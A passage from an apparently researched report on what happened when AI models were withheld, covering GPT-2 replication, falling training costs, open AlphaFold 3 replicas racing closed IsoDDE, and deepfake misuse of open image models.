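The argument that GPT-2 was easy to replicate is less decisive than it looks. Plenty of people in 2019 could have found $50,000 and a few months of skilled work, but a spammer would have had little reason to. Once the weights were online, the spammer only needed to download them. The argument about detection is stronger, and the dataset gave it some unexpected support. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*, Facebook used OpenWebText to develop RoBERTa, a model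 for analysing language. OpenAI then built its own detector of GPT-2 text on RoBERTa. OpenWebText has also outlasted the model it was made for, with about 1.2 million downloads in February 2023 from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### The student who held back

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained what he believed was a copy of the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2. He said he would release it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimates that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the work. Google lent him the rest of the computing power, on a machine he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's.

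The copy turned out to be poor. With OpenAI's help Leahy measured it properly, and Leahy's *Addendum* gives the perplexities:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last words of story passages) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly news) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy thought his model was less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2. He had guessed at settings the paper omitted, such as how the size of each training adjustment changed over time. He had also used a different optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights, because the usual one needed more memory than he had. His first evaluation had hidden the model's weakness, partly because test text had got into the training data. His attempt failed even though he had enough hardware and the published paper. Two other students with similar backing succeeded a couple of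 months later using Grover's code.

When Leahy learned how weak his model was, he became more inclined to release it, since most of the safety concerns no longer applied. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff had not convinced him to hold it back. Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, persuaded him with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that someone will eventually build a model that really is dangerous, and that by then researchers need to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns and not punishing anyone for publishing late. Leahy also worried that someone could use his weights as a head start in training a better copy, though he admitted that releasing them would have had far less impact than releasing the original.

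He didn't have a GPT-2-class model, so his decision is poor evidence that restraint kept one off the internet. It does show that OpenAI's example could persuade someone who had publicly disagreed with it.

### The six-month review and the full release

OpenAI released the 774-million-weight version of GPT-2 on 20 August, announcing it in its six-month review, *GPT-2* (2019). OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had publicly released a 1.5-billion-weight model. It also said that Hugging Face and the Grover team had adopted staged releases of their own, and that the start-up AI21 Labs had published only a 345-million-weight version of its text generator. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". OpenGPT-2 came out a few days later.

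OpenAI kept to its schedule despite the replication. It said it did so to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. For about the last eleven weeks, the delay could no longer keep a model of this size from anyone who wanted one. When OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019), language models larger than GPT-2 were also public.

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had seen no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not know of every threat, and that motivated groups could replicate language models without waiting for a release. Meanwhile, its partners at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism had shown that misuse was feasible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

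Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model. Its August release of the 774-million version had added 0.65 points. If the students' OpenGPT-2 was as good as the full model, it added only about 0.19 more, so the marginal risk of releasing it was small by this measure.

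### Was the delay futile?

Researchers disagreed from the start about withholding the full model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some called it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. Replication gave the critics a better argument. If two students with no experience could rebuild the model in about six months, withholding it cannot have stopped a state or a well-funded propaganda operation that wanted one.

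That seems right, but OpenAI had claimed only to buy time, not to stop such groups. It got roughly six months in which nobody could download a model of this size. The case that the staged release was futile is strongest for the period after August, when the copy was available and the original was still closed.

The value of the six-month delay depends on how people used it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, explains that OpenAI wanted time to check the model for bias and prepare for misuse while the public got used to large language models. During the delay, four outside institutions studied the models, and OpenAI published samples of GPT-2's output for people building detectors. But detection remained unsolved. OpenAI had said in August that a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate, and the one it released in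 November caught about 95 percent of the full model's text. If the purpose was to have a working defence ready before the release, the delay ended too soon. OpenAI also chose its own partners. The Stanford report suggests that a neutral board should make such choices, since auditors who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

### Did most replicators hold back?

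The more favourable reading is that the norm OpenAI was trying to establish was working, since more than five groups could have published a copy by August and none had. This reading has some support, as Hugging Face and the Grover team said they were following a similar approach, and Leahy publicly changed his mind.

OpenAI could count only the replication groups that talked to it, and anyone training a copy for propaganda was unlikely to do so. OpenAI said these conversations were awkward because they involved proprietary systems, which suggests that some of the groups had ordinary commercial reasons to keep quiet. If a company withheld a model because it hoped to sell it, that is not evidence that a safety norm was working.

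Restraint of this kind is also fragile, because one release undoes everyone else's. Suppose six groups have a copy and each independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all six do is

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

With ten groups it falls to about 0.35. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one member of a group can act alone, whoever most favours acting makes the decision. Here that was Gokaslan and Cohen, who had considered the risks and concluded that publishing would help, so a norm of restraint would have worked only if they had accepted it too.

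In November, after OpenGPT-2 had been public for more than two months, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't settle whether the delay was useful. If it had been preventing widespread abuse, some might have appeared in those weeks. But abusers may have been slow, they may have gone unnoticed, or GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth using. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more coherent. Solaiman noted in 2023 that some people still recommended staged release, but she is not a neutral source, since she was lead author of OpenAI's report on the policy, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

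*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Jack Clark, who worked on the decision at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, looks back on it. Clark argued that one can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of predicting when, which is a serious problem for anyone who bases present policy on future risks. This seems to fit GPT-2, since convincing machine-written text did become a widespread problem, but years later and with much better models.

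The staged release delayed easy public access to the largest GPT-2 model by about six months, and OpenAI used part of that time well. Replication ended the delay earlier than OpenAI had planned. Whether the delay prevented any harm is unknown, and the harm it could have prevented was probably small.

### What the same model costs now

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, has retrained GPT-2 several times and published the bills. His 2024 run trained the full 1.5-billion-weight model in 24 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, for $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). (Willison's figure of about $20 for a "GPT-2 class" model, from a month earlier, probably refers to the smallest version.) The run cost about a 74th of the $50,000 for OpenGPT-2. The two were about 4.9 years apart, so the yearly rate of decline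 was

$$\left(\frac{50{,}000}{672}\right)^{1/4.9} \approx 2.4$$

In other words, each year the same job cost a little over 40 percent of what it had cost the year before.

In January 2026 Karpathy cut the cost to $73, for three hours on the same kind of machine. His *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026) compares this with an estimated $43,000 for OpenAI's original run, which used 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour. The cost therefore fell by a factor of nearly 600 in seven years, or about 2.5 per year. By March the project's page, *nanochat*, gave a price of about $48, or around $15 on spare capacity that the cloud provider can take back at any time.

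Karpathy attributes the fall in the cost of training GPT-2 to better chips, software, algorithms and data. Between 2019 and 2024, the cost of renting the hardware fell from $256 to $28 an hour, and the training time fell from 168 hours to 24. Newer chips accounted for much of both reductions. Between 2024 and January 2026, the machine stayed the same and the rent barely changed, but better software, training methods and data cut the training time by a further factor of eight.

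Another project isolates the effect of better methods by keeping the hardware fixed. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, training the smallest GPT-2 to a set level of accuracy took 45 minutes on eight H100s in early 2024. Contributors cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds, about 19 times faster than at the start.

nanochat's *Leaderboard* shows that the best time for training Karpathy's larger model to match GPT-2 fell from 3.04 hours to 1.80 between 29 January and 9 March 2026. Lower-precision arithmetic and larger batches of training text together saved about 17 minutes. Switching to a better dataset, Nvidia's ClimbMix, saved about 44. The last 13 minutes came from improvements that an AI agent found by running experiments on a smaller model without human direction.

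The 2026 prices are for a easier target than the 2024 price. Karpathy's 2024 run trained a network of GPT-2's full size, while the 2026 runs use a different design and only have to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. A $48 run does not reliably do that, since only four of seven identical runs in early March beat GPT-2. Some of the tests use exam-style questions, which a model trained on educational text could answer well without being any better at writing fake news.

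Falling training costs explain why nobody could have restricted access to GPT-2 for long, but they had little effect on what happened in 2019. With costs falling by a factor of 2.4 a year, a $50,000 training run would have cost about $26,000 by the end of OpenAI's nine-month delay. Either sum would have been trivial for a government and too much for most spammers, who could wait for someone else to publish the weights.

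## How did researchers rebuild AlphaFold 3 and pursue its closed successor?

Researchers copying AlphaFold 3 had an easier start than the students who copied GPT-2, who had to rebuild its training data first. Google DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 3 mainly on a public archive of molecular structures and had described its design in a journal. About six months after the paper appeared, at least four groups had working versions. Another company later used data and code from such replicas to try to match IsoDDE, a closed successor whose design outsiders don't know.

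### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Measuring these shapes in a laboratory is slow and expensive. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's earlier model, predicted the shapes of single proteins so well that Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and ligands, according to Isomorphic Labs (2024), the DeepMind spin-off using it to develop drugs. A ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein, and most conventional drugs are small ligands.

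The user enters the sequence of each chain and the identity of any small molecules. The software then looks up related proteins from other organisms, because amino acids that tend to change together over the course of evolution are often in contact. It divides the whole complex into N tokens, usually one for each amino acid and one for each atom of a drug. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, reduce the rest of the calculation to two steps, which AlphaFold 3 and its replicas share:

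$$H = \text{Trunk}(\text{input}), \qquad \text{structure} \sim \text{Diffusion}(\,\cdot \mid H)$$

The trunk is a large network that fills in H, the pair representation, which is a table with a row and a column for every token. Each cell holds a list of numbers (128 of them in AlphaFold 3) describing how two tokens relate. The table for a complex of 1,000 tokens has a million cells. The network revises the table several times and checks pairs against third tokens. For example, if A touches B and B touches C, A and C cannot be far apart.

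The diffusion module then places the atoms. It starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step, guided by the table. In *Open source protein models*, scalingbiotech compares this to an image generator, with the sequence as the caption and the atoms as the pixels. Because the starting positions are random, every run gives a slightly different structure, so users normally generate several and keep the one with the highest confidence score from the model.

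### The paper without the code

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the code or the weights. Researchers could use the model only through a web server and only for non-commercial work. DeepMind said this balanced access for research against its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*.

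Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code, but never got it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). On 14 May, he and other scientists sent the journal a letter of protest, which more than 1,000 people eventually signed. In GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, Stephanie Wankowicz, who co-wrote the letter, described how colleagues had reacted to the paper's claims: "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them." The server didn't help much, since nobody could run it on the thousands of molecules a serious test needs.

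*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, seemed to suggest that biosecurity was a reason for withholding the code. An opinion article in Undark points out that DeepMind never explicitly gave that reason; the company's stated motive was commercial.

DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months. No replica was available yet, so the protest explains the promise better than competition does. On 11 November 2024 the company put the code online and offered the weights to academics on request. Tom Goddard told a mailing list that approval took two to three days (Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*). Only non-commercial organisations, such as universities and government bodies, may use the weights or the resulting structures, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes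 AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* adds that the terms also forbid training similar models on AlphaFold 3's output, which rules out distillation, at least for people who respect the licence. Drug companies, which had the most obvious use for the model, still could not use it in their own drug programmes.

### Who built the replicas?

The first replicas came from the large Chinese technology companies Baidu and ByteDance, the American start-up Chai Discovery, and a small team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which built Boltz-1. The doctoral students Jeremy Wohlwend and Gabriele Corso and the researcher Saro Passaro led the MIT team. According to Ouyang's *Democratizing science with Boltz-1*, they built the model in four months and wanted companies to be able to use it. The project needed far more GPUs than their laboratory had, so the team obtained computing from the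 US Department of Energy and from Genesis Therapeutics, a drug company. The public data also took work. Wohlwend said that the Protein Data Bank, the archive of measured structures, was made for biologists and has many odd cases that developers discover only by trial and error.

OpenFold3 is closer to a community project than the others. The OpenFold consortium formed in 2022 because DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2's weights but not its training code. Its members include Bristol Myers Squibb, Bayer and Roche, and Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University does much of the scientific work. OpenFold3 has been slower than the other projects, and it aims to copy AlphaFold 3 as closely as possible and let other people repeat the training.

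Most of the tests of these models use a measure called DockQ, which scores how well a prediction places two molecules against each other. It averages three quantities:

$$\text{DockQ}=\frac{1}{3}\left[F+\frac{1}{1+(i/1.5)^2}+\frac{1}{1+(s/8.5)^2}\right]$$

F is the share of the real contacts between the two molecules that the prediction reproduces. The other two terms are errors in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre): i is the typical error in the position of the atoms where the molecules meet, and s is the error in the position of the smaller molecule once the larger one is lined up with its true structure. A perfect prediction scores 1. By convention, a score of at least 0.23 is acceptable, 0.49 is medium quality and 0.80 is high quality.

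A prediction can be rated "acceptable" and still be quite inaccurate. If it gets only a fifth of the contacts right, with errors of 4 ångströms at the interface and 10 ångströms for the smaller molecule, its DockQ is (0.20 + 0.12 + 0.42) / 3, or about 0.25, which counts as a success. A chemist could use it to see roughly where two proteins meet, but not to redesign the surface between them.

The last column of the table gives the share of acceptable predictions on 2026ARK-AB, a test of recently published structures of antibodies, which are immune proteins that attach to a target, the antigen. Many modern drugs are antibodies. The company Aureka assembled and ran the test. It built none of the models listed, but it had an interest in how they did because it was about to release a rival model.

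| Replica | First release | Builder | Licence | Training code public? | Success on 2026ARK-AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | August 2024 | Baidu | Non-commercial | Not at launch | Not tested |
| Chai-1 | September 2024 | Chai Discovery | Apache 2.0 | No | 16.7% |
| Protenix | By November 2024 | ByteDance | Apache 2.0 | Yes | 50.0% (version 1, from 2026) |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | MIT | MIT | Yes | 25.0% |
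| OpenFold3 | October 2025 | OpenFold consortium | Apache 2.0 | Yes | 21.9% (first preview) |

(Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence both allow commercial use.)

### Which replicas matched the original?

Protenix has the best claim to matching AlphaFold 3. Jang and colleagues at the South Korean institute KAIST, who built none of these models, ran Protenix-v1 and AlphaFold 3 on the same inputs. On FoldBench, a general test, Protenix placed 62.7 percent of ligands correctly, against 61.2 percent for AlphaFold 3. For pairs of ordinary proteins, the scores were 74.5 and 74.1 percent. These differences are too small to mean anything, so Protenix equals AlphaFold 3 on these two tasks.

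Antibodies were harder. Protenix-v1 scored 47.6 percent on FoldBench's antibodies and AlphaFold 3 scored 52.4 percent. On Aureka's test, which Jang and colleagues repeated, the scores were 45.9 and 47.7 percent. That is a near miss, but this version of Protenix came out more than a year after ByteDance's first one. Earlier replicas were much further behind. Independent researchers tested several models on unfamiliar antibodies in July 2025, in *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes*, and found that AlphaFold 3 beat both Boltz-1 and Chai-1. (AlphaFold 3 itself did worse on complexes unlike those in its training data.)

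Antibodies are difficult partly because evolution supplies few clues about them. An antibody and its antigen don't evolve together over millions of years the way two partner proteins in a cell do. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* that the loops that grip the antigen are also flexible and vary greatly from one antibody to the next. Copying AlphaFold 3's overall design was evidently enough to match it where the evolutionary clues are good. Matching it on antibodies took longer and probably depended on training details that are harder to get right from a paper.

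OpenFold3 scored poorly in Aureka's test, but its developers have since released a second preview. By their own assessment in *OF3p2 technical report*, it is close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy and is the only replication near that level that others can retrain from scratch, because they published all the data as well as the code. Publishing everything also made OpenFold3 useful to other developers in a way that its test scores don't measure.

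### IsoDDE and the argument over private data

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE. Outsiders know it mainly through the company's 27-page report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), which gives many results but says almost nothing about the method. The company kept the model for its own drug programmes and its partners, and did not offer anyone else even a web server.

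Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* reports that IsoDDE correctly placed 50 percent of the ligands least like anything in the training data, compared with 23.3 percent for AlphaFold 3. The article also reports that IsoDDE made high-quality predictions for 39 percent of 334 unfamiliar antibody complexes, compared with 17 percent for AlphaFold 3 and 2 percent for Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1.

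Unlike AlphaFold 3, IsoDDE also estimates binding affinity (how strongly a drug binds to its target) and can find places on a protein where a drug might bind without information about the drug. On one standard set of drug targets, its affinity estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with laboratory measurements, compared with 0.78 for a slow physics-based method that needed a measured structure to start from. Isomorphic Labs (2026) illustrates the search for binding sites with cereblon, a protein on which researchers had long known of one main site. From the sequence alone, IsoDDE located that site and a hidden one that a laboratory had only recently discovered.

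Nobody outside the company can check these claims. In *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, amorehead objects that there is no service to which outsiders can submit molecules to test them, and worries that other industrial laboratories will follow the example. The scientists quoted in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* mostly took the results at face value. They disagreed about whether the improvement came from drug companies' unpublished structures, which most outsiders can't get, or from a better method, which others could find.

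AlQuraishi called IsoDDE a major advance. He was most impressed by its success with drug molecules very different from its training examples, and inferred that Isomorphic had "done something pretty novel". That suggests the method was important, though he added that outsiders know nothing of the details. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, was more cautious about the data. He noted that Isomorphic had long tried to get access to industry's private structures before the report, so outsiders can't tell how much those structures helped. Corso, who now leads the company behind the Boltz models, doubted that private data had been essential, because his own team was still getting large gains from public data. He has better evidence on this than most people, but he also has a commercial interest in the answer.

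Isomorphic's statements don't settle how much IsoDDE's performance depends on private data. Its president, Max Jaderberg, credited a mixture of computing, data and algorithms. He also said that the versions the company uses with partners include different data from the version in the report. Retraining IsoDDE without any private data would measure that dependence directly, but only Isomorphic can do that.

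### OpenDDE, a replica made from replicas

Aureka, which has offices in California and Shanghai, released OpenDDE on 3 July 2026, 143 days after the IsoDDE announcement. It published the weights, training code and test set under a licence that permits commercial use. In its press release, Aureka (2026) says it builds infrastructure for AI-driven drug discovery as a business, so OpenDDE is not a volunteer effort.

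Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe how they built OpenDDE in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*. The model has 655 million weights and keeps AlphaFold 3's general design. The main change is to the pair representation, where each cell holds 384 numbers instead of 128. This makes the central part of the trunk about three times as large, and it takes about nine times as much computation to run. OpenDDE also splits each amino acid into its backbone and side chain before placing the atoms, so that it can model how these smaller pieces fit. Another part of the training scores the surfaces where molecules meet on whether they face each other, leave a realistic gap and avoid overlapping, and pushes the prediction's score towards that of the real structure.

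Training used 400 GPUs for six weeks and then 64 newer ones for a week:

$$400 \times 42 \times 24 \;+\; 64 \times 7 \times 24 \approx 414{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $830,000, more than sixteen times the cost of OpenGPT-2. The estimate excludes salaries, failed runs and five weeks of data preparation on 80 GPUs. Most university laboratories can't afford this, though a well-funded start-up can.

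OpenDDE would have cost even more to build without the earlier replicas. Hua and colleagues took their weighted selection of measured structures from Protenix. Aureka also used large sets of predicted structures that OpenFold had published, made by following a recipe in the AlphaFold 3 paper. During the longest stage of training, Protenix's selection supplied 50 percent of the examples and OpenFold's sets supplied 35 percent, so teams copying AlphaFold 3 had already prepared and given away 85 percent of the material. More data came from DeepMind's public database of AlphaFold predictions. Antibody structures from a public database made up 13 percent of the final stage and were not used in the first two.

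The models are similar enough in design that a single program can run them. *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* provides the weights of seven open models, including OpenDDE, converted to the format DeepMind's own code uses. The package omits AlphaFold 3's weights because Google still requires people to request them directly.

The 143 days measure how long the public waited for an open model that its builders could compare with IsoDDE, but they are a poor guide to how long such a model takes to build. Preparing the data and training the model took twelve weeks, or 84 days, if Aureka did one after the other. That leaves 59 days for designing the model, trying out ideas and writing the paper. Aureka may well have started before February. Even if it didn't, most of the material it started from had taken other groups two years to produce.

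### Is OpenDDE as accurate as IsoDDE?

Hua and colleagues say that OpenDDE achieves "IsoDDE-level co-folding accuracy", where co-folding means predicting the structures of several molecules together. Their best evidence is on antibodies. On 2026ARK-AB, OpenDDE made acceptable predictions in 66.4 percent of cases, compared with 50.0 percent for Protenix-v1 and 51.0 percent for ESMFold2, another open model, released in May 2026. They report 70.0 percent for OpenDDE on FoldBench's antibodies.

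IsoDDE's reported score on FoldBench's antibodies is 75.6 percent. Elsewhere in the same paper, Hua and colleagues plot antibody accuracy against the amount of training for several models, and OpenDDE falls below the IsoDDE reference level. They write that OpenDDE is "narrowing the gap" and that more training might narrow it further. They concede that they know too little about IsoDDE to tell which differences come from design, data or scale. OpenDDE is therefore an attempt to match published scores, and it is not known whether the two models work the same way.

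As an outside check, Jang and colleagues ran OpenDDE and AlphaFold 3 under the same conditions. Isomorphic had also compared IsoDDE with AlphaFold 3, so AlphaFold 3 can serve as a common baseline. The comparison is rough because the two groups did not use identical settings or, in the last row, the same antibodies.

| Test (percent successful) | AlphaFold 3, from Isomorphic's report | IsoDDE, from Isomorphic's report | AlphaFold 3, run at KAIST | OpenDDE, run at KAIST |
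|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoldBench antibodies, acceptable or better | 47.9 | 75.6 | 52.4 | 59.4 |
| FoldBench ligands | 64.9 | 76.0 | 61.2 | 55.3 |
| Least familiar ligands | 23.3 | 50.0 | 28.9 | 15.6 |
| Unfamiliar antibodies, high quality only | 17 | 39 | 21.6 | 32.2 |

OpenDDE, the best-known attempt to match IsoDDE, is better than AlphaFold 3 on antibodies but worse on ligands. On antibodies, it succeeds at the high-quality level about 1.5 times as often as AlphaFold 3, while Isomorphic reports that IsoDDE succeeds 2.3 times as often. Of the 90 least familiar ligands, OpenDDE got 14 right and AlphaFold 3 got 26. Hua and colleagues say they concentrated on proteins and antibodies, and they don't claim that OpenDDE is good at docking drugs. But placing unfamiliar drug molecules was the part of IsoDDE that most impressed AlQuraishi.

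OpenDDE did better in a second outside test. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that it scored 76.1 percent on FoldBench's antibodies, which would put it level with IsoDDE. Tamarind sells access to these models, though the paper's author says he was sceptical of the developers' claims until he ran the tests. He used an older published score for AlphaFold 3 instead of running it again. On a stricter test that Aureka did not design, OpenDDE's lead over AlphaFold 3 shrank to 3.6 points, or 7.3 points for a version that Aureka tuned for antibodies.

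OpenDDE's score on nearly the same FoldBench antibodies thus ranges from 59.4 percent at KAIST to 70.0 at Aureka and 76.1 at Tamarind. That spread is larger than the gap between most of the models in these comparisons. Part of it may come from groups running different versions, since OpenDDE's download page offers separate general and antibody-tuned weights. Scores also depend on how many structures are generated for each complex. On 2026ARK-AB, generating more raised Aureka's own success rate from about 63 percent to 69 percent. The rate would have reached almost 90 percent if someone who knew the answer had always picked the best structure, because OpenDDE often produces a good structure but ranks a worse one above it. That test also has few independent cases, which adds an error of about four points to each score. Apheris, a company that reviewed the Protenix-v1 paper, notes that existing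 antibody tests lead to inconsistent conclusions.

With measurements this loose, it is very hard to show that an open model equals one that only its developer can run. OpenDDE matches IsoDDE's reported score for acceptable antibody predictions in one of three tests, and no result shows it matching IsoDDE on ligands. The two cannot be compared on binding affinity, because Hua and colleagues describe affinity prediction as future work. Boltz-2 is open and does predict affinity, but Isomorphic reports that IsoDDE outperforms it.

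A good predicted structure is also not enough to estimate affinity. Liang and colleagues at Fudan University ran AlphaFold 3, OpenDDE and two other open models on 4,184 pairs of antibodies and antigens with laboratory evidence of whether they bind. The predictions only partly separated binders from non-binders. For choosing among antibodies aimed at the same antigen, the model's confidence in the parts of the antibody away from its binding loops was more useful than its confidence in the interface. A drug developer who has OpenDDE still needs laboratory tests to find out which designs work.

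Aureka built OpenDDE with public data and still improved on AlphaFold 3's antibody predictions by a wide margin, which supports Corso's view about private data, at least for antibodies. The question remains open for ligands. Private data would be expected to help most there, because drug companies' unpublished structures are largely of small molecules bound to proteins. OpenDDE did fall short on ligands, but Aureka didn't really try to improve ligand prediction, so this result can't show that private data is necessary.

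### Combining the open models

Anyone with the weights of several models can also combine those models. Jang and colleagues did this without retraining any of the large models. They trained small networks to translate one model's pair representation into another's, averaged the translated representations, and used one model's diffusion module to place the atoms. With OpenDDE placing the atoms and AlphaFold 3, Protenix and ESMFold2 contributing their pair representations, the success rate on FoldBench's antibodies rose from 59.4 to 68.2 percent. On the least familiar ligands it rose from 15.6 to 24.4 percent, still below AlphaFold 3 on its own. In a few cases the combination produced the right structure where all four models had failed individually, because each had captured a different part of the interface.

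Researchers could include AlphaFold 3 because DeepMind had given academics its weights. They can't include IsoDDE, whose weights Isomorphic has shown no sign of sharing. On 17 November 2026, four and a half months after OpenDDE came out, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion, partly to develop IsoDDE further, and still described the model as proprietary.

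## What followed when image, voice and biology models were withheld?

Isomorphic Labs keeps IsoDDE closed for commercial reasons. The developers of several image, voice and biology models withheld theirs at least partly because they feared misuse. Open image and voice models with similar capabilities have been available for years, so there is now some evidence to check those fears against. Some of the recorded harm came from hosted services and would have happened without any open release.

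### Images: DALL-E 2 and its open rivals

On 6 April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The company had removed the most explicit sexual and violent images from the training data and tried to stop the model from producing realistic faces of real people. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, filters also rejected prompts and uploaded pictures that might break the rules, and the company used both staff and software to check for misuse.

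At first, only selected users could try DALL·E 2. They had made over three million images by 18 May, when OpenAI announced that it would admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). At that pace, admitting a million people would have taken about 19 years, but OpenAI opened a test version more widely in July and dropped the waiting list in September. By then, more than 1.5 million people were making over two million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

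Volunteers had already tried to copy OpenAI's previous image generator, the first DALL-E, which the company showed in January 2021 but did not release. Boris Dayma and several collaborators built DALL-E Mini that July, during a programming event for which Google lent the chips. Their model was about 27 times smaller than the original and took three days to train. It became very popular in June 2022, while most people were still waiting for access to DALL-E 2. DALL-E Mini could put celebrities in absurd settings, but it smeared their faces, and people were unlikely to mistake the results for photographs. It therefore barely affected the safety case for restricting DALL-E 2, which was worrying because its images were realistic.

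Stable Diffusion did have that realism. Its weights went online on 22 August 2022, 138 days after the announcement of DALL-E 2. Researchers at LMU Munich and the start-up Runway developed it. Stability AI, another start-up, paid for the computing, and the German non-profit LAION supplied an index of captioned web images. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said training took 150,000 GPU-hours, or about $600,000 at market prices. That is twelve times the figure for OpenGPT-2, the students' copy of GPT-2, and it excludes salaries, failed runs and LAION's work. Stable Diffusion was not clearly as good as DALL-E 2 at following complicated descriptions, but it could make convincing pictures of people on a good home computer.

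OpenAI greatly expanded access in July, before Stable Diffusion was released, so the open model can't have been the only reason for doing so. It may have led OpenAI to end the waiting list sooner. OpenAI's explanation is that it had learned from early users and gained confidence in its safety systems.

Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off by editing the code. For version 2, released in November 2022, Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data, but it couldn't withdraw the earlier versions. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that version 1.5 was still getting over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face more than two years after version 2 came out.

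### Counting the misuse of open image models

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute searched Civitai, a site where people share altered versions of open image models. They found 34,439 versions tagged "celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Nearly all were made to produce realistic pictures of one identifiable person. The researchers then examined popular versions of two model families on Civitai and Hugging Face and labelled 2,083 of them as deepfake models, 96 percent of which depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

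Four-fifths of the celebrity models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of post-training. Ordinary post-training may change every number in a model's weight matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns a correction, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. If B is 3,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 3,000, the correction contains only 96,000, about 1 percent as many. This makes it quick to train and easy to share. Hawkins and colleagues found guides to training one with only 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The correction does nothing without the original weights, so this trade exists only because companies published them.

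Better open models seem to have made the problem worse. In August 2024 Black Forest Labs released Flux, an image generator with downloadable weights, and uploads of celebrity models to Civitai rose sharply the same month. Hawkins and colleagues found that 44 percent of the December Flux LoRAs they examined depicted identifiable people.

These counts of tools can't be converted into a number of victims, because somebody who downloads a model might never use it or might make thousands of pictures on a private machine. A model's purpose is often unclear too. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be vague about their models' purpose, and 14.5 percent of the celebrity models carried the tag "sexy". Survey data come closer to measuring harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries in which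 2.2 percent said somebody had made sexual images of them without their consent, but the figure doesn't show which kind of software the makers used.

In May 2025 Civitai promised to remove all models of identifiable people, including every one in the study, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). Removal makes such models harder to find but doesn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.

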